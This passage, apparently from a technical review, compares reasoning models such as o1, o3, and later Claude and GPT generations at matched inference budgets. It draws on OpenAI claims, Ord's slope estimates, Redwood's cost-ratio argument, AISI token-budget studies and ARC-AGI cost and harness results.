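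Because the weights are fixed, the score differences between levels measure S_r(C) − S_r(c), the compute step of the train-first order. They include the interaction between training and compute, because each model had already learned to use its thinking tokens. GIM has no matching test of a model without reasoning training on a large budget, so its results can't show the compute-first split.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI at a range of budgets, up to 30 million tokens per attempt, with the same tools and prompts. Newer generations usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably, and tests at small budgets could miss some of that progress. This is consistent with an interaction between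 model and budget, in which better models gain more from the same extra compute. In half of the main runs, the models were told whether each submission was correct, so those results are closer to pass@k than to single-answer accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range.

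## Comparing o1, o3 and later models at equal budgets

A new reasoning model can outscore an older one because its accuracy-compute curve is higher, meaning it is more accurate at the same budget, or because it uses more compute on much the same curve. OpenAI said that o3 improved on o1 in both ways. The public evidence suggests that the curve rose from o1 to o3 and kept rising in later models, but the size of the rise depends heavily on how one measures it.

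One measure of a newer model's improvement is how many more points it scores with the same compute, and another is how much less compute it needs for the same score. Suppose the newer model scores 15 points higher at every budget. The older model needs about 3 times the compute to match it if accuracy rises by 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but 1,000 times if accuracy rises by only 5 points. A modest improvement in the model can therefore save a huge amount of compute when accuracy rises slowly with compute.

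### OpenAI's equal-cost claim

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had scaled up both training compute and inference-time reasoning about tenfold. It also said that o3 did better than o1 in ChatGPT "at equal latency and cost" and kept improving when it had longer to think. OpenAI did not explain what had grown tenfold at inference. It could be the length of a typical answer, or only the longest reasoning the company had tried.

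The post includes charts of score against cost for o1 and o3 on AIME and GPQA. OpenAI said that on the 2025 AIME, o3's cost-performance frontier "strictly improves" over o1's, which means o3 scores higher at any given cost. It did not comment on the GPQA chart.

Equal cost does not mean equal compute, though, and OpenAI gave no token counts. Before the price cut of June 2025, o3 cost $40 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60. If the charts use those prices, o3 could generate 50% more tokens for the same money. On a curve that rises 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, those extra tokens would add about 5 points. The latency claim has a similar weakness, because faster hardware or software would let o3 generate more tokens in the same time.

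The main scores in the post are not matched for budget, since OpenAI ran its models at high effort. Some of the most striking scores also involve tools. With a Python interpreter, o3 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, and OpenAI warned against comparing such results with those of models without tools.

### o1 and o3 at the programming olympiad

OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* has better evidence that scores rose at a given inference budget. It compares o3 with o1-ioi, the version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.

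OpenAI had built an elaborate procedure around o1-ioi:

1. It split each problem into its separately scored subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model wrote 256 test inputs per subtask, and OpenAI grouped together the programs that gave the same output on all of them.
3. OpenAI ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failed tests. It tuned the penalties on earlier olympiads.
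4. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

For o3, OpenAI put the whole problem in one prompt, drew 1,024 samples, and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute.

| System | Samples | Submissions per problem | Selection | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 50 | Hand-built procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | 10,000 | None | 362.14 |
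| o3 | 1,024 per problem | 50 | Most test-time compute | 395.64 |

The gold-medal threshold was about 360. With 50 submissions, o3 beat what o1-ioi could achieve when the official grader checked 10,000 programs per problem.

o3 also used at most about a tenth as many samples. The exact ratio is unclear, because the paper gives o1-ioi's 10,000 samples as a figure per subtask in one place and per problem in another. It gives no token counts either. o3's samples would have had to be at least ten times as long to use as many tokens as o1-ioi's, which is possible if OpenAI's tenfold increase in reasoning refers to the length of each answer. But even if the totals were equal, o3 scored 183 points more under the same submission limit, so the curve almost certainly rose.

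Although o3 used a simpler selection rule, it still did some checking. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often also wrote a slow but reliable program and compared its outputs with those of the faster one. OpenAI had not designed this strategy by hand, and it did part of what o1-ioi's grouping procedure had done. Training moved some of the checking into the chain of thought, where it still uses tokens.

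The paper doesn't report a score for 50 randomly chosen o3 samples, so the value of choosing the longest ones is unknown. Choosing the longest is a surprising rule, because o3's wrong answers on ARC-AGI tended to be longer than its right ones. OpenAI also ran o3 on the olympiad problems after the contest, though it says that the problems are newer than the model's training data and that it searched for leaks.

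Ratings on Codeforces show a similar pattern. The specially trained o1 reached 1,807 without the selection procedure. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised that to 2,092, and the full procedure raised it to 2,214. An early version of o3 reached 2,724. Under the standard Elo formula, that 510-point lead over o1's best result means o3 would finish ahead about 95% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, OpenAI gave every model five tries to produce a candidate fix, and o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points. Neither comparison controls for how much text the models generated.

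Hand-built procedures remained useful after o3. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each group in turn, much as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines further training with a designed loop that repeatedly generates and corrects programs. A model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore still gain from designed search, even though the training can evidently replace some of it.

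### Ord's slopes for training and inference

Ord tried to measure how much reinforcement learning raises the curve. He started from the paired AIME charts in o1's launch post, which have no numbers on their compute axes, and judged that each covers a hundredfold range. He then added a chart from o3's launch video. The last two columns here follow from his readings:

| What increased | Range | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase | Log-odds per tenfold increase |
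|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1's inference compute | 100× | 20% to 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
| o1's reinforcement learning compute | 100× | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning compute, o1 to o3 | 10,000× | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 0.76 |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helped about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference. Half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. So if o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o1 should need roughly three times as many tokens to match it. Ord found that gap in an OpenAI chart comparing the two models. He also found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond.

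Based on the inference slope in the table, a model that needs a third as many tokens to reach the same score would score about 14 points higher at equal reasoning length. Reasoning for ten times as many tokens would add 30 points. By these estimates, o3 would have improved on o1 at equal length, but the tenfold increase in reasoning could have added about twice as much.

#### How firm the estimates are

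The comparison of slopes depends on the hundredfold ranges that Ord inferred. If the training chart covered a thousandfold range, its slope would be 11 points per tenfold increase, and ten times the training would raise the score only as much as 2.3 times the inference. If it covered a tenfold range, the slope would be 33 points, and training would be slightly more effective than inference. The similar slope in the launch-video chart makes an error that large less likely, if Ord is right about that chart's scale.

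The training slope may also partly reflect extra inference compute, because o1's reasoning may have grown longer during training. If it did, reinforcement learning raised the score at equal reasoning length by even less than the table suggests.

The threefold gap between o1 and o3 may be a gap in cost rather than tokens. Ord describes the chart as plotting performance against tokens, but the o1 and o3 charts in OpenAI's release post plot it against cost. If he took the gap from those charts, and they use the prices at the time, the gap in tokens is only twofold.

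The gap cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because OpenAI may have built o3 on a newer base model and also trained it to use tools. GPT-5 is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning it used. Ord pointed out that a threefold gap would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but that increase is inferred from the gap, so it does not test the theory.

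A reasonable rough estimate is that o1 needed two to three times as much compute as o3. This figure reflects all the changes between the two models.

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning can still be well worthwhile when it starts from a small share of training compute. In Ord's illustration, it raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, or about 9%, and cuts the tokens used on every question by two-thirds. The trade-off worsens as reinforcement learning grows. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, a point Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

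### Cost compared with a person's

Ord worries that gains from longer reasoning will become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that token use can rise either because models use more compute on tasks of the same size or because they take on bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer. Redwood proposes dividing the model's cost by the cost of paying a person to do the same task, and counts only a rise in that ratio as inference scaling.

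Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. One model spends $5 on a one-hour task, and its successor spends $40 on an eight-hour task. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but it is still 5% of the human cost. If the successor had spent $40 on the one-hour task, it would have cost 40% as much as the person, and another eightfold increase would make it more expensive than the person.

Redwood draws curves of this kind, in which cost rises in proportion to task length up to a point and then much faster. Redwood says the data are made up, so the curves illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from handling bigger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, and considers the gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception.

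Some real data point the same way. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) plotted the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task against the time the task takes a skilled person. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time. AISI reports a fitted exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If this means that token use is proportional to human time raised to that power, doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2, so the number of tokens per hour of human time stays level or falls.

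However, AISI's rough examples don't fit that reading well. AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, so tokens increase roughly a thousandfold while human time increases 60-fold. The analysis behind the exponent had not yet been published, so the support for Redwood is tentative.

Redwood's distinction matters less for o1 and o3 on fixed tests. The time a person needs to solve an AIME problem doesn't depend on which model attempts it, so o1's extra tokens count as inference scaling by Redwood's measure too. Those tokens were still cheap compared with a person's time. Contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. At $60 per million tokens, even a 20,000-token answer from o1 cost $1.20, equivalent to $6 an hour. The o3 preview's larger ARC-AGI run cost thousands of dollars per puzzle, far more than a person would cost.

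### Later generations at shared token budgets

In a June 2026 study for AISI, McFadyen and colleagues compared generations without reading values off a developer's charts. They tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also reused results for ten models on a set of hacking tasks. o3 is the oldest of those ten, and the study does not include o1.

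In the main experiment, each model attempted up to 100 tasks per benchmark, with ten attempts at each task. The token limits covered everything the model read and wrote. When the text became too long, the model summarised its earlier work and continued.

In five of the ten attempts, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended once an answer was fully correct. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved and a prompt to revise it or try something different. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, even when the model had no feedback. All the scores are therefore closer to pass@k than to single-answer accuracy. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

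The table shows what the larger budgets added and how the newest model compared with the oldest. The last two columns are the study's regression results converted into percentages.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Limit in the study | Points gained from the larger budget | Share of tasks solved, newest minus oldest | Tokens per solved task, newest against oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | +63 points | No clear change |
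| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | +19 points | No clear change |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | +25 points | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software fixes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | +4 points | −19% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | +10 points | −49% |
| Hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | +49 points | −75% |

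A task counts as solved here if the model succeeded in at least two attempts. The FrontierMath figures are shaky because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, all public.

The models shared the same limits, so the fifth column is good evidence that the curve rose. Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark with the same allowance. They did not always use fewer tokens per solved task, but that comparison is slightly unfair to them because they also solved harder tasks. On the four benchmarks where they did use fewer tokens, they still used fewer on the tasks that every model could solve.

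#### The gap at small and large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether newer models also gain more from each increase in budget by ranking the models by release date and by how steeply their scores rose with the budget. The rank correlation was 0.94 on the hacking tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. With six models, 0.60 means that the newer model's score rose more steeply in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. On the other three benchmarks, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.20, so newer models did not consistently gain more from a larger budget.

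Newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets on all six benchmarks, and on some, their success rates rose more steeply as the budget grew. Longer runs therefore don't fully explain their lead.

AISI measured the widening gap on hacking tasks by estimating the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's best models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the task length doubles in about five-eighths of the time it takes at the smaller budget.

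The 14-hour figure needs some caution, because AISI says elsewhere that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Some of the latest models also solve nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so the set is too easy to show how much the larger budget helps them.

An earlier post, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that models solved about 8% of tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs at the larger limit cost around $10 on average. The post also cited results from the evaluation group METR suggesting that this continued improvement may not hold for all software tasks.

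Telling the model whether its answers were right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where raising the budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. On FrontierMath, the gains were almost the same, at 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without.

McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total budget across ten separate attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. Compared with spending the whole budget on one attempt, this raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models tended to benefit less from separate attempts, and three of the six did worse on FrontierMath with them. The newer models had become better at using one long attempt, the approach o3 had seemed to take at the programming olympiad.

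Models that use the same number of tokens may still use different amounts of compute, and outsiders can't check this because the models' sizes are secret. The study used one fairly simple setup for all of them, and a setup designed for a particular model might change the ranking.

### The falling cost of the o3 preview's score

ARC-AGI-1 has a longer record because, after testing the o3 preview, ARC Prize began requiring an efficiency measure with each score. The o3 costs below are based on o3-pro's price, as in ARC Prize's latest revision.

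| System | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, extra-high effort | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 2026 | 92.5% | $2.33 |

Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves SOTA on ARC-AGI with 390X Efficiency Boost* (2025) reported the GPT-5.2 Pro result from an ARC Prize announcement. The Claude figures come from ARC Prize's thread of test results, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three versions of Gemini 4 at 98.5%. Because these scores are tied so close to the maximum, the test can no longer be used to rank the best models.

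The cost of beating the o3 preview's best score fell about 390-fold in a year, and about 6,800-fold by the time of Opus 4.8. Much of that drop comes from using the preview's highest-compute run as the baseline. The preview used 170 times the compute to go from 75.7% to 87.5%, so a model that could gain those 12 points without the extra samples would already be 170 times cheaper. Compared with the preview's 6-sample run, which scored 75.7%, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points more at a bit less than half the cost. That is a large improvement, but a much smaller drop in cost than 390-fold.

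#### Price or tokens?

The cost of a task is roughly the number of tokens times the price of each, and ARC Prize's figures for the later models do not separate the two. Some simple limits help. The preview's larger run used 57 million tokens per task. If GPT-5.2 Pro had used as many, its price would have had to be about 20 cents per million tokens to give a cost of $11.64. The table shows how many tokens the later costs would buy at two more realistic prices, which are examples and not the models' actual prices:

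| Price per million tokens | Tokens for $11.64 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | Fall from 57 million | Tokens for $0.67 (Opus 4.8, low) | Fall from 57 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 1.5 million | 39-fold | 84,000 | 680-fold |
| $80 | 146,000 | 390-fold | 8,400 | 6,800-fold |

At either price, most of the fall comes from using fewer tokens. Lower prices explain at most a factor of ten, the difference between the two rows. By contrast, the o3 price cut of June 2025 made answers cheaper without reducing the number of tokens they needed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims both fewer output tokens and lower costs for those models.

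Better general reasoning is only one possible reason for the fall in tokens. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues that the performance of reasoning models depends on how well their training covers a subject, and that this has created new forms of benchmark contamination. By 2026 the ARC format had been public for years. A model that has learned the usual kinds of puzzle can find the rule sooner, which raises its ARC-AGI score at a given budget without necessarily helping as much elsewhere.

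Chollet and colleagues also show that token use can vary widely within one generation of models. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version built to reason for longer, used 138,000. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, a system from the company Poetiq used more inference by having Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers. This raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Opus 4.8 at low effort later scored 62% for $1.68 per task, about an eighteenth of the cost of Poetiq's system.

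### One model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, complicates the comparison because the setup around a model can matter more than its reasoning effort. The test consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and gets a higher score for using fewer actions.

ARC Prize tests models in two ways. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other setup, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results from September 2026, with the cost of the whole run:

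| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points more through the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard setup. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, and the model used 49% fewer tokens with it on the combinations of game and effort level that both setups solved. The weights were the same, so the improvement came from letting the model keep its earlier reasoning.

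In both setups, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest, perhaps because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves. Using the effort setting as the compute axis in a plot of scores would therefore put the adapter's runs in nearly the reverse order of their actual costs.

GPT-6.2 Astra repeated the pattern in November 2026, scoring 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. The 70.3% figure is from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore gained about 8 points over GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup and almost nothing with the adapter, where the older model had already reached the ceiling.

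Comparing scores across the two setups would make progress look much faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely shared comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra's score came from the adapter. If Sol's score came from the standard setup, the gap between the two models on that setup is 55 points instead of 92.
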